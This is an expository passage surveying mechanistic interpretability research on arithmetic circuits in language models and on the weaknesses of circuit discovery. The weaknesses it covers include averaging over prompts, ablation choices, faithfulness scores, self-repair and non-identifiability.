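A small network can learn a clean algorithm. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained small transformers on modular addition, in which numbers wrap around like the hours on a clock, so that 9 + 5 = 2 when the modulus is 12. According to *Leaving the Cave by Breaking the Symmetry* (2026), the network saw only 30% of the possible pairs of numbers during training but eventually got all the others right.

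Nanda and colleagues found that the network turns numbers into angles and adds the angles. Let p be the modulus, k a whole number and w = 2πk/p. The network represents a as the cosine and sine of the angle wa, does the same for b, and combines them through identities such as

cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa) cos(wb) − sin(wa) sin(wb)

Each candidate answer c then receives the score cos(w(a + b − c)), which reaches its maximum of 1 when c is correct.

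One circle is too imprecise. With p = 113 and k = 1, an answer that is off by one still scores 0.998. The network therefore uses several circles with different values of k, as *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) explains. On the circle with k = 30, the same wrong answer scores only about −0.10. An answer that is off by 49 scores almost as high as the correct one on that circle, but it scores −0.91 on the first circle. When the network adds up the scores, the correct answer has the highest total.

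This network also adds up contributions that are inconclusive on their own, but unlike the heuristics in the bag, they all come from a single formula. Anyone who knows the formula and the values of k can work out what the network does with any pair of numbers, whereas predicting what Llama3-8B does requires a long list of heuristics and their strengths.

Failing to find a formula is weak evidence that there is none, though. When networks learned modular multiplication, their activity seemed to involve every frequency at once, which earlier researchers took as a sign of a less interpretable algorithm. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) traces the apparent disorder to the researchers' choice of mathematical tool. When the modulus is prime, every number except zero is a power of a single base, so multiplying two numbers means adding their exponents. With a modulus of 7, for example, 2 = 3² and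 6 = 3³, so 2 × 6 = 3⁵ = 5. Once the analysis arranges numbers by exponent, only a few frequencies remain, and the network turns out to be using the clock method.

Something similar could be true of arithmetic in language models, since Nikankin and colleagues acknowledge that they defined their heuristic types by looking for patterns people can recognise.

### Numbers on a helix

Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, argue that language models do use a version of the clock method. They studied GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama3.1-8B, and found that these models represent a number as a point on a generalised helix. The helix has one straight component, which grows with the number, and four circular ones, which repeat every 2, 5, 10 and 100. The position on the circle that repeats every 10 gives the number's last digit.

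They tested this by patching in the nearest point on a fitted helix in place of the model's actual activations for the first number, then measuring how much this raised the logit of the right answer. In GPT-J, the helix raised it by up to 7.21, compared with 8.34 for the actual activations and 3.09 for a polynomial with the same number of terms. So the helix captures most of what the model uses.

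In one account of how GPT-J adds a and b, a few attention heads copy the helices that represent the two numbers to the final position. MLP blocks 14 to 18 build the helix for a + b, and blocks 19 to 27 mostly turn it into an answer. When the researchers replaced the inputs of the top 1% of neurons with values calculated from the helices, the model kept about 75% of the performance it had with the real inputs.

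Kantamneni and Tegmark could not isolate the most important step in the account, which is how the MLP blocks turn the helices for a and b into one for a + b. They suspect that the blocks use the trigonometric identities, but their evidence is mainly about the blocks' inputs and outputs. They also allow that the clock method may be one of several methods in the same model, partly because the helix for a + b had less effect in Llama3.1-8B.

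### Telling the accounts apart

The two accounts overlap because digit patterns also repeat at regular intervals. Having a 5 in the tens place repeats every 100 numbers, having a given last digit every 10, and being even every 2. In Nikankin and colleagues' grids, a neuron that responds to one part of the circle for last digits would look like a digit heuristic, so finding more such neurons can't decide between the accounts.

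The accounts differ over other neurons. The list of heuristics includes remainders after division by 3, 7, 11 and 13, and one subtraction neuron responds to results divisible by 8. None of the four circles repeats at those intervals. The accounts also differ over the effects of interventions. If the model adds angles, changing an angle should shift the answer by the corresponding amount in every problem, and in every task that uses the same mechanism. If the model instead has separate rules, changing one should mainly affect the problems that fit it.

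The two teams also tested GPT-J under different conditions. Kantamneni and Tegmark used numbers up to 99 and added instructions to the prompt, and the model got 80.5% of the additions right. It got only 23% right on Nikankin and colleagues' bare prompts, which used numbers up to 300. Each team may have described part of what the model does.

Several later studies found more organisation than "bag" implies. Baeumel, Gurgurov and colleagues (2025), in *Modular Arithmetic*, identified separate groups of neurons for the units, tens and hundreds digits of a result. While Llama 3 8B computed 347 + 231 = 578, they replaced the activity of its units neurons with that from 261 + 512 = 773. If the group controls only the last digit, the answer should become 573. Across 200 additions, such swaps produced the predicted answer 51% of the time for units, 33% for tens and 68.5% for hundreds. The rates were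 lower in the 70-billion-parameter model. A carry from the swapped digit mostly failed to reach the next digit, so some other part of the model probably handles carries.

Baeumel and colleagues suggest that many heuristics are fragments of these digit circuits. For example, a neuron that responds to even results belonged to the units group, and one that responds to results from 900 to 999 belonged to the hundreds group. This is plausible, but they checked it only by inspecting a small sample. On average, about 60% of the MLP neurons in a layer also belonged to one of their groups, so this circuit is much less compact than the one Nikankin and colleagues found.

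*Arithmetic in the Wild* (Feucht, Haklay and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence for a shared procedure. The researchers asked Llama-3.1-8B questions such as "what month is six months after August?" The model first adds 6 and 8 to get 14, then converts 14 to February. When the researchers patched activity from the month question into an ordinary addition problem, the model tended to answer 14. The same 28 neurons in layer 18 contribute to sums of numbers, months, weekdays and hours, and they fall into clusters that each calculate the sum for one period. The researchers could also steer the answers about months using directions they had found with ordinary addition, but they had to make the intervention ten times stronger than the model's own activity, which suggests that other processes also affect the answer.

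This two-step description also explains some mistakes. On month questions that the model got wrong, such as which month is twenty months after October, patching into addition still gave the correct sum 63% of the time. In those cases, the model had added correctly but failed to convert the total into a month.

In *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?*, Naganna, Sijan and Kalita (2026) found that Llama-3-8B also uses many of the same neurons for plain arithmetic, Python code and word problems. They took problems that the model solved in code or words but not in plain arithmetic, and copied the activity of the shared neurons from the successful run to the failed one. This corrected more than 97% of the failed additions and subtractions. The answer is already emerging in the layers containing these neurons, so the result shows that they carry it in every format, but is weaker evidence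 about why the model failed. The heuristic labels were less stable than the neurons. On average, only 31% of the shared neurons belonged to exactly the same heuristic types in all three formats, although most of the labels overlapped.

Together, these studies suggest that the heuristics are probably related. Many seem to be parts of a mechanism that works on digits or periods and that the model uses in several tasks. But nobody has yet shown how the neurons calculate every part of a sum, including the carries. The evidence for a shared procedure is also mostly about addition, so multiplication may still rely on something closer to a bag of unrelated heuristics.

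### Facts recalled by addition

Contributions can add up in the same way outside arithmetic. In *Summing Up the Facts*, Chughtai and colleagues (2024) studied how language models complete factual statements. In a small dataset, they found several distinct mechanisms that add to the right answer's score, none sufficient alone.

As a simplified example, suppose a model has to complete "The Colosseum is in the country of". One mechanism might make words connected with the Colosseum more likely, such as "Rome", "gladiators" and "Italy". Another might make the names of countries more likely. "Italy" would be the most likely completion because both mechanisms favor it, even though neither looks up the country the Colosseum is in.

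Earlier circuit studies had missed some of these mechanisms. Chughtai and colleagues found them by widening the scope of the circuit analysis. A search could also find all the mechanisms but report them as a single circuit for recalling facts, which would hide that they do different things.

### The right parts with the wrong description

Suppose a search correctly identified the heads and neurons of Llama3-8B's addition circuit, and a researcher summarised their role as "adds the two numbers". The summary would correctly predict most of the model's answers but would be misleading about how the model produces them. Ablating one heuristic spoils some of the sums that fit it and leaves others correct, whereas someone who pictured the usual written procedure would expect ablating one step to spoil every sum that needs it. They would also look for a failed step whenever the model made a mistake,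 and the summary would give them no reason to expect the model to do better on some pairs of numbers than on others.

A defender of circuit research can reply that circuit methods uncovered these heuristics. Nikankin and colleagues used activation patching, ablation and faithfulness scores, and the bag of heuristics is itself a mechanism with identifiable parts. On this view, the mistake is to expect a single rule. Queloz and Beckmann (2026) similarly argue in *A Polyphonic Conception of AI Understanding* that a language model's outputs come from coalitions of parallel mechanisms, whereas people tend to assume that a capacity has a single mechanism behind it. Some of these parallel mechanisms duplicate or drown out others, and different coalitions may each be enough for the same task.

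The reply is right about arithmetic, and a failure to find one rule should not count as a failure of the tools. But arithmetic is an unusually easy case. The important neurons were few enough to find by patching them one at a time. The researchers could also list every problem and its correct answer in advance, and plot each neuron's activity on a grid with one operand on each axis. A tendency such as flattering the user has no comparable grid, so the same tools might find the neurons involved without giving researchers any way to recognise what those neurons have in common.

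## How datasets, averages and size limits hide mechanisms

Nikankin and colleagues could plot every addition problem on a grid, so a neuron that mattered only for certain sums was easy to spot. Most circuit searches instead average attribution scores over all prompts and keep the top-ranked edges. Either step can hide a mechanism before anyone measures how good the circuit is.

### Averages and cut-offs

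Suppose a dataset has 600 prompts, and edge A has an attribution score of 1.0 on 30 of them and 0 on the rest, so its average is 0.05. Edge B scores 0.1 on every prompt, so its average is 0.1. If the cut-off falls between these averages, the circuit will include B and leave out A, although A scores ten times as high as B on those 30 prompts. The circuit might then lack part of a mechanism for an unusual sentence structure because B, which might help only slightly with any text, has the higher average.

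A faithfulness score averaged over a dataset hardly changes when a circuit leaves out an edge that matters on only a few prompts. Suppose ablating edge A lowers the logit difference by 1.0 on 30 of 600 prompts and has no effect on the rest. The average then falls by 0.05. If the full model scores 3.0 more than the empty one, faithfulness falls by 0.05/3.0, or less than 0.02. A search that stops at a faithfulness of 0.8 could leave out about twelve such edges. Averaging can also hide an edge that matters on every prompt, because a score of +1 on half the prompts and −1 on the other half averages to zero.

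Suppose that 1,000 components contribute equally to a behaviour and that their effects are additive. Each is responsible for 0.1% of the behaviour, so a circuit that accounts for 80% of it needs at least 800 components. A better ranking wouldn't make the circuit smaller, because every component contributes the same amount.

The result depends on how the search sets its limit. If it looks for the smallest circuit that reaches 80% of the behaviour, it will return 800 components, and the researchers should see that the mechanism is spread out. If it keeps the top 5% of components, it will return 50 that produce 5% of the behaviour. Small errors in the scores would decide which 50, and a second search with new prompts might return an almost entirely different set. The same would be true of a habit, such as hedging, that many components each strengthen a little.

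Edge A would rank first if researchers analysed its 30 prompts separately, but no choice of prompts would produce a small circuit from the 1,000 equal components.

### One circuit for two tasks

Rai and colleagues studied what averaging does by deliberately mixing tasks. In one mixture, half the prompts were additions and half were entity binding, in which a model reads a list such as "The medicine is in box D, the rose is in box C" and has to complete a sentence about what one box contains. They searched Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with additions only, with entity binding only and with the mixture, using 600 prompts each time and keeping the top 5% of edges. They then measured each circuit's faithfulness on new prompts from both tasks:

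| Prompts used in the search | Faithfulness on arithmetic | Faithfulness on entity binding |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic only | 0.92 | −0.17 |
| Entity binding only | 0.12 | 0.60 |
| Half of each | 0.92 | 0.70 |

Each circuit found for a single task is nearly useless outside that task. But the circuit found on a mixture of the two tasks does at least as well on each task as the circuit found for that task alone. Researchers who saw only the mixture circuit's scores could easily conclude that the model has a single mechanism for both tasks.

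The edges suggest that the mixed circuit contains two mechanisms. Of its edges, 28% appear in both single-task circuits, 15% only in the arithmetic circuit, 55% only in the entity-binding circuit and 2% in neither. All three circuits are the same size, so the mixed one contains 43% of the arithmetic circuit's edges, but it matches that circuit's score. Each circuit has 5% of the model's roughly one million edges, which is evidently enough for two mechanisms. The search found both in this case, but someone trying to name the role of each part would be trying to fit two procedures into one description.

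Rai and colleagues also varied the proportions in steps of ten percentage points. In Llama, faithfulness on each task generally stayed close to that of the task's own circuit, even when the task supplied only 10% of the prompts. In GPT-2 small, the indirect object task needed a 30% share to reach 88% of its own circuit's faithfulness, and a 40% share to match it. Averaging therefore seems to lose minority mechanisms less readily than the example of edge A suggests, at least when the circuit can be large. However, the experiment didn't include shares below 10%, and a rare mechanism could easily be used on a smaller share of prompts.

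The result also depends on how researchers estimate the scores. With a cruder form of attribution patching, the circuit from the same mixture scored 0.71 on arithmetic but only 0.08 on entity binding, so the mechanism behind half the prompts was almost entirely missing from the circuit. Rai and colleagues conclude that a search can merge two mechanisms without this showing in the faithfulness score, but doesn't always do so.

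### Variants of one task

A model may use several mechanisms across the prompts for a single task, which is a more realistic worry than researchers accidentally mixing additions with questions about boxes. To test this, Rai and colleagues wrote 32 variants of four tasks. In the indirect object task, for example, they added a third person, put the sentence in the passive or replaced the names with labels such as "Person X". They searched for a circuit on each variant separately, then tested it on other variants that differed in one respect. They counted a transfer as a failure if the circuit did worse than the other variant's own circuit by more than chance variation in the test prompts could explain.

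Circuits transferred in both directions for 43 of the 136 pairs of variants, in one direction for 86 and in neither for 7. Those seven pairs are the best evidence of separate mechanisms. Four of them come from the indirect object task, where switching between names and labels broke the transfer both ways in all three models. In GPT-2 small, the circuit found with names scored 0.56 on prompts with labels, compared with 0.83 for the labels' own circuit. The circuit found with labels scored 0.60 on prompts with names, compared with 0.73 for the names' own circuit. The other three pairs involve questions about the last of eight boxes.

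One-way transfers are harder to interpret. In Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the circuit found with questions about the first of the eight boxes scored 0.27 on questions about the last, while the best-matched circuit scored 0.93 on those questions. The circuit for the last box did work for the first. The model might use one mechanism for both and need an extra part for the last box, or it might use two mechanisms that partly overlap.

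The totals mainly reflect entity binding, which supplied 101 of the 136 pairs. All nine pairs from a task that involved completing repeated sequences transferred in both directions, and none of the five arithmetic pairs failed in both directions. Changing the wording therefore doesn't always make the model use a different mechanism.

Comparing the circuits' edges adds only limited evidence. In the seven pairs that failed both ways, the two circuits shared between 30% and 48% of their combined edges. But when Rai and colleagues ran the search on separate halves of the same variant's prompts, the two resulting circuits shared only 58%. Much of the difference between any two circuits is therefore noise, and different sets of edges can sometimes do the same job.

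### Grouping prompts before the search

Rai and colleagues propose sorting the prompts before averaging. Their program computes an attribution score for every edge on each prompt and finds the smallest set of edges that accounts for 99% of the total. Two prompts with similar sets probably rely on similar computations, so the program compresses each set into twenty numbers and groups the prompts by applying a standard clustering method to those numbers. An ordinary circuit search then runs on each group. If the program put the 30 prompts that need edge A in their own group, the edge would average 1.0 there instead of 0.05.

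This worked well when the dataset contained different tasks. The program had no task labels, but every group it formed contained prompts from only one task. In GPT-2 small, it formed four groups for the indirect object task and three for sequence completion. Each group's circuit was generally faithful only on its own task.

Results within a single task were less convincing. For the seven pairs that had failed to transfer either way, the program mostly put the two variants in different groups, and in four of the seven the resulting circuits clearly covered different variants. Random groups produced a recognisable boundary in two of the seven. For the other 129 pairs, the program's groups weren't consistently better than random ones. The program seems to detect large differences between mechanisms but not subtle ones.

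The researchers also had to tell the program how many groups to form within a task. When it chose the number itself, it typically split two or three variants into ten groups. A researcher investigating a new behaviour wouldn't know the right number, and might not be able to tell what the prompts in a group have in common. The method also assumes that attribution scores reflect how the model processes each prompt, so errors in the scores can produce the wrong groups. It can't help with the 1,000 equal components, which would look equally unimportant in every group.

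### One circuit per prompt

Researchers can avoid averaging altogether by tracing a separate circuit for each prompt. Franco, Rohr and colleagues (2026), in *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models*, do this by asking why each attention head attends where it does. Before the model converts them into weights, a head's attention scores have the form

score = xᵈ · Ω · xˢ

Here xᵈ is the residual stream at the position the head is attending from, xˢ is the stream at a position it might attend to, and Ω is a matrix built from the head's query and key weights. The stream is the sum of earlier components' outputs, and Ω can be split into a sum of simple parts, each of which reads one direction at each of the two positions. Multiplying out these sums turns the attention score into a long sum, with one term for each combination of an earlier component and a direction.

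A program removes these terms one at a time, starting with the one that affects the attention weight most, until the weight falls below a threshold. The removed terms are the *signals* that made the head attend to that token. The program starts with the components that directly affect the answer and works backwards, repeating the procedure for the earlier heads that sent the signals. It needs only one run of the model and no corrupted prompts.

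For the indirect object task in GPT-2 small, circuits averaged 85 nodes and 154 edges. The circuits formed distinct clusters depending on how the researchers wrote the prompts. The order of the two names made a large difference in GPT-2 small, while Pythia-160M was more sensitive to small changes in wording. Heads received different signals in different clusters, so Franco and colleagues conclude that the models have several ways of identifying the right name. Averaging over all the prompts would combine these methods.

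The models were also given the task in several languages. The circuits used many of the same components in each language, but the signals between those components were often specific to one language. A diagram showing only heads and blocks would make the circuits look more alike than they are.

Many of the signals are still unexplained. The researchers had a language model describe each signal, then tested whether the description fitted texts where the signal was strong better than it fitted random texts. By this fairly lenient standard, 63% of the signals were interpretable in GPT-2 small but only 31% in the larger Gemma-2 2B. The method also explains attention but not the computation inside MLP blocks, so it would be less useful for arithmetic, where those blocks do most of the calculation. Explaining a behaviour would still require working out which of the thousands of separate circuits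 are instances of the same mechanism.

### Swapping the examples

Replacing a few prompts with others that mean the same can change the circuit that a search finds. Anani, Lorenz and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Circuits*, attribute this to overfitting, in which the search picks up accidental properties of the examples along with the behaviour. Their procedure deletes each prompt with probability p, runs an ordinary search on the prompts that remain, and repeats this many times. It labels an edge "in" if the edge appears in more than a proportion τ of the resulting circuits, and "out" if it is absent from more than τ of them. It abstains on the remaining edges and leaves them out of the circuit.

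Anani and colleagues derive a guarantee that, with high confidence, these decisions will survive any r additions, deletions or substitutions of prompts, where

r = log(1.5 − τ) / log p, rounded down

If τ is 0.95 and p is 0.9, then r is 5. The formula works because a changed prompt can affect a run only if the procedure doesn't delete it. The chance that the procedure deletes all five changed prompts is 0.9⁵ = 0.59, so at most 41% of runs can turn out differently. An edge that appeared in more than 95% of the circuits would still appear in more than 54%, which is a majority.

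In tests on GPT-2 small, circuits built this way needed up to 80% fewer edges than ordinary ones and were at least as accurate. The procedure also worked on image models. In a circuit for recognising African crocodiles, it kept neurons that respond to teeth and dropped one that responds to birds.

The guarantee covers only five changes to a dataset of 600 prompts, so it wouldn't cover rewriting every prompt. Extending the guarantee to 59 changes with the same τ would require p = 0.99, which would leave each search with about six prompts.

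A stable circuit can also be incomplete. With p = 0.9, each run would keep about 60 of the 600 prompts, of which about three would need edge A. The edge's average would usually stay near 0.05, so it would rarely make the cut-off and would not enter the final circuit. If chance decided which 50 of the 1,000 equal components made the top 5% in each run, each component would appear in about one run in twenty, and the procedure would leave out practically all of them. A stable circuit can therefore be small because the procedure removed accidental edges or because it removed rare or widely spread mechanisms. The accuracy of the circuits in GPT-2 small suggests that the dropped edges mattered little to average performance on those tasks, but average performance is poor evidence about rare mechanisms.

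### Heads, blocks and neurons

Whether a mechanism looks compact also depends on the unit researchers choose. If the 1,000 equal components were neurons in two MLP blocks, a search over whole blocks would return a circuit with two nodes. That circuit would be small and faithful, but it wouldn't distinguish this behaviour from anything else the two blocks do.

Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, measured this trade-off in five models with two to four billion parameters. Their six tasks included addition, Boolean logic, indirect object identification and multiple-choice science questions. They defined a task's circuit as the units that ranked in the top 10% by attribution score on at least half of the task's 1,000 prompts. The units were attention heads and MLP blocks in one analysis, and individual MLP neurons in another.

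They then measured two properties. *Consistency* is how much of a typical prompt's own circuit the task's circuit covers. *Specificity* is how much more accuracy a task loses when researchers ablate its own circuit than when they ablate the circuits of the other five tasks.

| Unit | Median coverage of a prompt's circuit | Average extra loss from ablating the task's own circuit |
|---|---|---|
| Attention heads and MLP blocks | 88.6% | 0.7 percentage points |
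| MLP neurons | 3.9% | 29.4 percentage points |

When circuits are made up of attention heads and MLP blocks, the same parts appear on nearly every prompt, but ablating another task's circuit does about as much damage as ablating the task's own. An MLP block contains thousands of neurons, so addition and Boolean logic could use completely different neurons in the same block. The block would still appear in both circuits, and ablating it would remove the neurons for both tasks. In Llama-3.2-3B, the circuits for all six tasks shared 14 MLP blocks and three attention heads. One of those heads mostly attended to the marker at the beginning of the text, whatever the task.

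The size limit makes this worse. The smallest model, Gemma 2 2B, has 208 attention heads and 26 MLP blocks, so the top 10% is about 24 components, and almost all of them were MLP blocks. Circuits for different tasks were therefore almost certain to overlap, and we would expect a model to do badly at almost anything without most of its MLP blocks. This makes the difference of only 0.7 points weak evidence that the tasks use the same mechanism. The ablations may just be too destructive to reveal a difference.

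Li and Subramani repeated the experiment with a second attribution method, which selected fewer MLP blocks in the Gemma models. The extra loss from ablating a task's own circuit rose to about 13 points in those two models but stayed close to zero in the other three.

Neurons have the opposite problem. Ablating a task's own neurons usually does far more damage than ablating another task's, but few of those neurons are important on most prompts. The arithmetic heuristics may explain why. A neuron that responds to results between 240 and 270 helps with 162 + 92 but not with 20 + 30. If each sum uses a different set of these neurons, most will be important on only a few prompts and won't reach the 50% threshold, just as edge A fell below the cut-off for the average. The task's circuit then contains only the few neurons that most sums share, which may not be the ones that determine the answer.

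Sparse autoencoder directions didn't solve this problem in Gemma 2 2B, the only model in which Li and Subramani tried them. The directions were about as specific as neurons and only slightly more consistent. The circuit for the indirect object task contained 256 directions that appeared on at least half the prompts, but ablating all of them left the model's accuracy at 100%. When Li and Subramani instead ablated the top 10% of directions for each individual prompt, the probability of the right name fell by a factor of more than 100,000. They conclude that the shared directions represent the sentence template, while those that select the name vary from prompt to prompt. If so, the circuit left out the directions that select the name.

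These measurements cover models of up to four billion parameters and short tasks with definite answers, so the results might differ for larger models or longer tasks. Which parts a circuit contains also depends on the attribution method. At the level of heads and blocks, the circuits that the two methods found for the same task shared only 23% of their combined components, while the circuits that one method found for two different tasks shared 56%. Li and Subramani ask whether researchers should let a circuit's parts vary with the input rather than treat them as a fixed set.

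## What a high faithfulness score does not show

A wrong or incomplete circuit can have a high faithfulness score, partly because ablating everything outside the circuit changes the conditions in which its parts work. But researchers usually accept a circuit once its score is high enough.

### How ablation changes the circuit's inputs

Suppose a neuron in a circuit becomes active only when its total input exceeds 5. In the intact model, other parts of the circuit supply 4, and components outside the circuit supply about 2 on every prompt. With mean ablation, the outside components still supply about 2 and the neuron works as usual. With zero ablation, its input falls to 4 and it stays inactive. The circuit would pass the first test and fail the second, although the model's mechanism is the same in both.

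Miller, Chughtai and Saunders warned in 2024 that faithfulness scores depend on the method of ablation. In *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?*, Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) call the change in a circuit's inputs *context distortion*. They asked whether it could lead researchers to choose the worse of two circuits. They compared only circuits of equal size, because a larger circuit would normally reproduce more of the model's behaviour.

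They measured each circuit in two ways. F is its faithfulness, here a measure of how close its output probabilities are to the full model's on 100 prompts. Q is generally the share of answers on which it agrees with the full model on 100 other prompts. If B is the circuit with the higher Q and W the one with the lower Q, the faithfulness score *misranks* the pair when

Q(B) > Q(W) but F(W) > F(B)

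Geng and colleagues took published circuits for four tasks in small language models, swapped some of each circuit's parts for parts outside it, and compared the altered circuits with each other. With *resampling* ablation, which replaces activity with activity from another prompt, the score misranked between 4.4% and 7.8% of pairs, depending on the task. For the task of choosing a year later than a given one, the rate rose from 4.4% to 53.4% when they calculated F with zero ablation. In those misranked pairs, the higher-scoring circuit did worse on the task by an average of 25.5 percentage points.

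They then compared circuits that four automated search methods had found for the same tasks, again with resampling:

| Search method | Misranked pairs | Average loss in Q |
|---|---|---|
| Attribution patching | 15.9% | 1.8 points |
| Attribution patching with averaged gradients | 24.4% | 1.1 points |
| Removing edges one by one with exact patching | 20.6% | 0.9 points |
| Learning which edges to keep | 13.2% | 2.0 points |

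Misranking was common here, but the loss was usually small. A loss of one point means that the chosen circuit disagrees with the model on one more answer in a hundred. Some of these misrankings may not involve context distortion. F compares whole probability distributions, while Q depends only on the top answer, so a small shift in probabilities can change Q and a larger one can leave it the same.

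To test whether context distortion was responsible, Geng and colleagues selected 100 pairs that the score misranked on both sets of prompts, with a loss in Q of at least half a point. They kept the circuits the same but restored the original activity of some connections outside them, trying up to 50 selections of connections for each pair. In 96 of the 100 pairs, at least one selection gave the better circuit the higher score, both on the prompts used in the search and on new ones. In 60 pairs, restoring about 5% of the available groups of connections was enough.

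This is good evidence that the replaced signals can determine which circuit gets the higher score. It doesn't show how many misrankings they cause, because the pairs were a selected sample and each pair's ranking had many chances to reverse. The restored signals might also contain information that the circuit would not compute itself, so the researchers treat restoration as a diagnosis and do not propose it as a new score.

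Q, the measure used to decide which circuit is better, has a similar weakness because it also comes from running the circuit with resampled activity outside it. Under zero ablation, F and Q involve different interventions, which may explain part of the rise in misranking. A circuit can match the model's answers without using the model's mechanism. The misranking rate therefore measures how often two tests of behaviour disagree, and researchers could accept the wrong mechanism more or less often than that.

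### When other parts compensate

Even a perfect choice of replacement activity would not solve the problem of redundancy. Suppose that parts A and B both detect a repeated name, and that a later part outputs 1 if it receives a signal from A or B:

| Ablated parts | Output |
|---|---|
| None | 1 |
| A | 1 |
| B | 1 |
| A and B | 0 |

If a model has two parts, A and B, that can each do a task without the other, ablating either one alone has no effect. A search that scores parts separately would therefore leave out both, although the model cannot do the task without at least one of them. Gradients don't help if the output has reached its maximum, because a small change in A then makes no difference. A search that removes parts one after another would discard whichever it tried first and keep the other. The resulting circuit would have a faithfulness of 1 but contain only half of the mechanism.

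Patching in the opposite direction would reveal both parts. In a corrupted run where A and B are inactive, restoring the clean activity of either one alone raises the output from 0 to 1. But this test fails when the later part needs signals from both A and B, because restoring only one then has no effect.

A backup that stays inactive until another part fails is harder to find. Suppose part A writes 1 and part B writes max(0, 1 − 2A). While A is working, B writes 0 and looks like a part that never does anything. If a researcher ablates A, B writes 1 and the total stays the same. Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) prove in *Conditional Co-Ablation* that a fully dormant backup can be impossible to distinguish from an irrelevant part using only each part's activity, its gradient and the effect of ablating it alone.

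Researchers call this kind of compensation *self-repair*. The backup name mover heads that Wang and colleagues found in GPT-2 small are an early example. In *The Hydra Effect* (2023), McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues found that when they ablated one attention layer of a language model, another layer compensated. This surprised them because it happened even in models trained without dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network during training and so might encourage backups.

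Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, looked for self-repair in individual heads on ordinary text. They compared the change in the right token's logit with the change in the head's *direct effect*, which is what the head itself adds to that logit:

self-repair = change in logit − change in direct effect

If a head directly adds 0.5 to the logit but ablating it lowers the logit by only 0.2, self-repair is 0.5 − 0.2 = 0.3. Rushing and Nanda found self-repair in several families of models, mostly in the later layers. It was usually incomplete and varied widely from token to token. Sometimes it exceeded the head's direct effect, so ablating the head raised the logit.

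Some self-repair happens without any component taking over the ablated head's work. Before a model calculates its logits, it divides the final residual stream by a measure of the stream's size. Ablating a head tends to make the stream smaller, so the division amplifies what the other components wrote. Rushing and Nanda estimated that this could account for about 30% of self-repair. How often the amplification occurs depends on the ablation method. For one head, on the tokens where it mattered most, it occurred on 91% of tokens with resampling, 99% with mean ablation and 100% with zero ablation.

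Gong and colleagues have since measured how the backup heads in GPT-2 small respond. When they ablated the three name mover heads, the logit difference fell only from 2.57 to 2.29, while the direct contribution of the eight backup heads rose from 0.57 to 1.68. Ablating all eleven heads together did 1.9 times the total damage of ablating each one separately. When the researchers ablated the name movers but held the backups at their original activity, the logit difference fell by a further 0.57, which suggests that the backups' response caused much of the repair. The division by the stream's size played a smaller role here, since the backups kept about 80% of their growth in importance when the researchers held that division fixed.

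Gong and colleagues also tried to find the backup heads automatically, by measuring how much the effect of ablating each head grew once the name movers were removed. Given a random backup head and a random other head, this method ranks the backup higher 94% of the time, compared with 67% for the best method that used only the intact model and 50% for chance. The evidence outside this well-known circuit is weaker. Across twelve further tests, the method's ranking agreed with an independent measure of repair only slightly better than chance (average correlation 0.12).

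A model can also compensate when a head is impaired but not removed. *When Bigger Becomes Brittle* (2026) describes compensation in Pythia-410M after researchers reduced the precision of some heads' weights. The paper also reports that GPT-2 XL, a larger version of GPT-2, recovered 0.97 logits of the expected loss after researchers ablated ten heads. Increased contributions from other heads and MLP blocks made up 0.51 of this.

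### Backups or counterweights

Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) argue in *Every Ablation Is a Dose* that apparent self-repair is often the removal of opposition. Suppose part A adds 3 to the right answer's logit, and a later part C reads A's signal and subtracts 1, leaving 2. If a researcher ablates A, C no longer receives that signal, so it subtracts nothing and the logit falls to 0. A's direct effect has dropped by 3 but the logit by only 2, so Rushing and Nanda's formula gives a self-repair of 1. Yet no backup has switched on, and C, a *counterweight* that was already active in the intact model, has only stopped subtracting.

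To test this, Ahmad and colleagues varied the strength of the main signal instead of simply removing it. They write a later part's contribution as

E = own + γλ

where λ is the strength of the signal and "own" is what the part contributes when the signal is absent. The intact model has λ = 1, a model without the signal has λ = 0, and one with the opposite signal has λ = −1. A counterweight has a negative γ. In the example, C has own = 0 and γ = −1, so it would start to support the answer if A's signal were reversed. A backup that switched on only after the signal had fallen to some level would produce a bend in the graph, but a counterweight produces a straight line.

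Four models of seven to nine billion parameters judged whether statements were true or false. In each model, one or two neurons carried slightly more than half of the preference for the right verdict. Of 81 later directions that these neurons could influence, 68 responded measurably to their signal, and 52 of those were counterweights. Straight lines fitted at three signal strengths predicted the contributions at other strengths fairly well. In GPT-2 small, seven of the ten name-task heads that the method could reach followed the same rule, and all seven were counterweights.

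On this account, zero, mean and resample ablation set the signal to different strengths, which also vary from prompt to prompt. Ablating the same neuron by different methods can therefore give different measurements of repair. The account is plausible, but most of the evidence comes from a single task with a one-word answer, and the researchers selected directions that write words related to truth and falsity.

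It also fits Gong and colleagues' measurements better than it might seem. The backup heads contributed 0.57 before the researchers ablated any name movers, and their response grew gradually as the researchers ablated more name movers. So these heads are not fully dormant, and the proof about dormant backups describes an extreme case. Whether the backups are fully or only partly dormant, ablating a part by itself gives a poor estimate of how much that part contributes.

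### Many circuits for one behaviour

In the example with A and B, a circuit containing only A, only B, or both has a faithfulness of 1. The number of equally good circuits can grow quickly. Suppose ten parts of a model make it more likely to hedge its answers, and it hedges whenever at least three of them are active. Then 120 different three-part circuits have perfect scores, and ablating any one of the ten parts, or even any seven, has no effect on whether the model hedges.

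A search for the smallest faithful circuit would return three parts, making the mechanism look compact when it is actually spread out. A faithful circuit for the 1,000 equal components would be large enough to reveal the spread. A small circuit with a high score shows that a few parts are enough to produce the behaviour, but many others may help to produce it in the intact model.

Bayat Makou and colleagues describe a 2025 study in which Méloux and colleagues looked for every valid explanation of some very small networks that computed Boolean functions, which have only true-or-false inputs and outputs. The researchers found many circuits that made no errors, several interpretations of each circuit, and several algorithms that matched the same network's internal activity. The number of explanations increased sharply with network size. This is called *non-identifiability*, meaning that the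 available tests don't pick out a single explanation.

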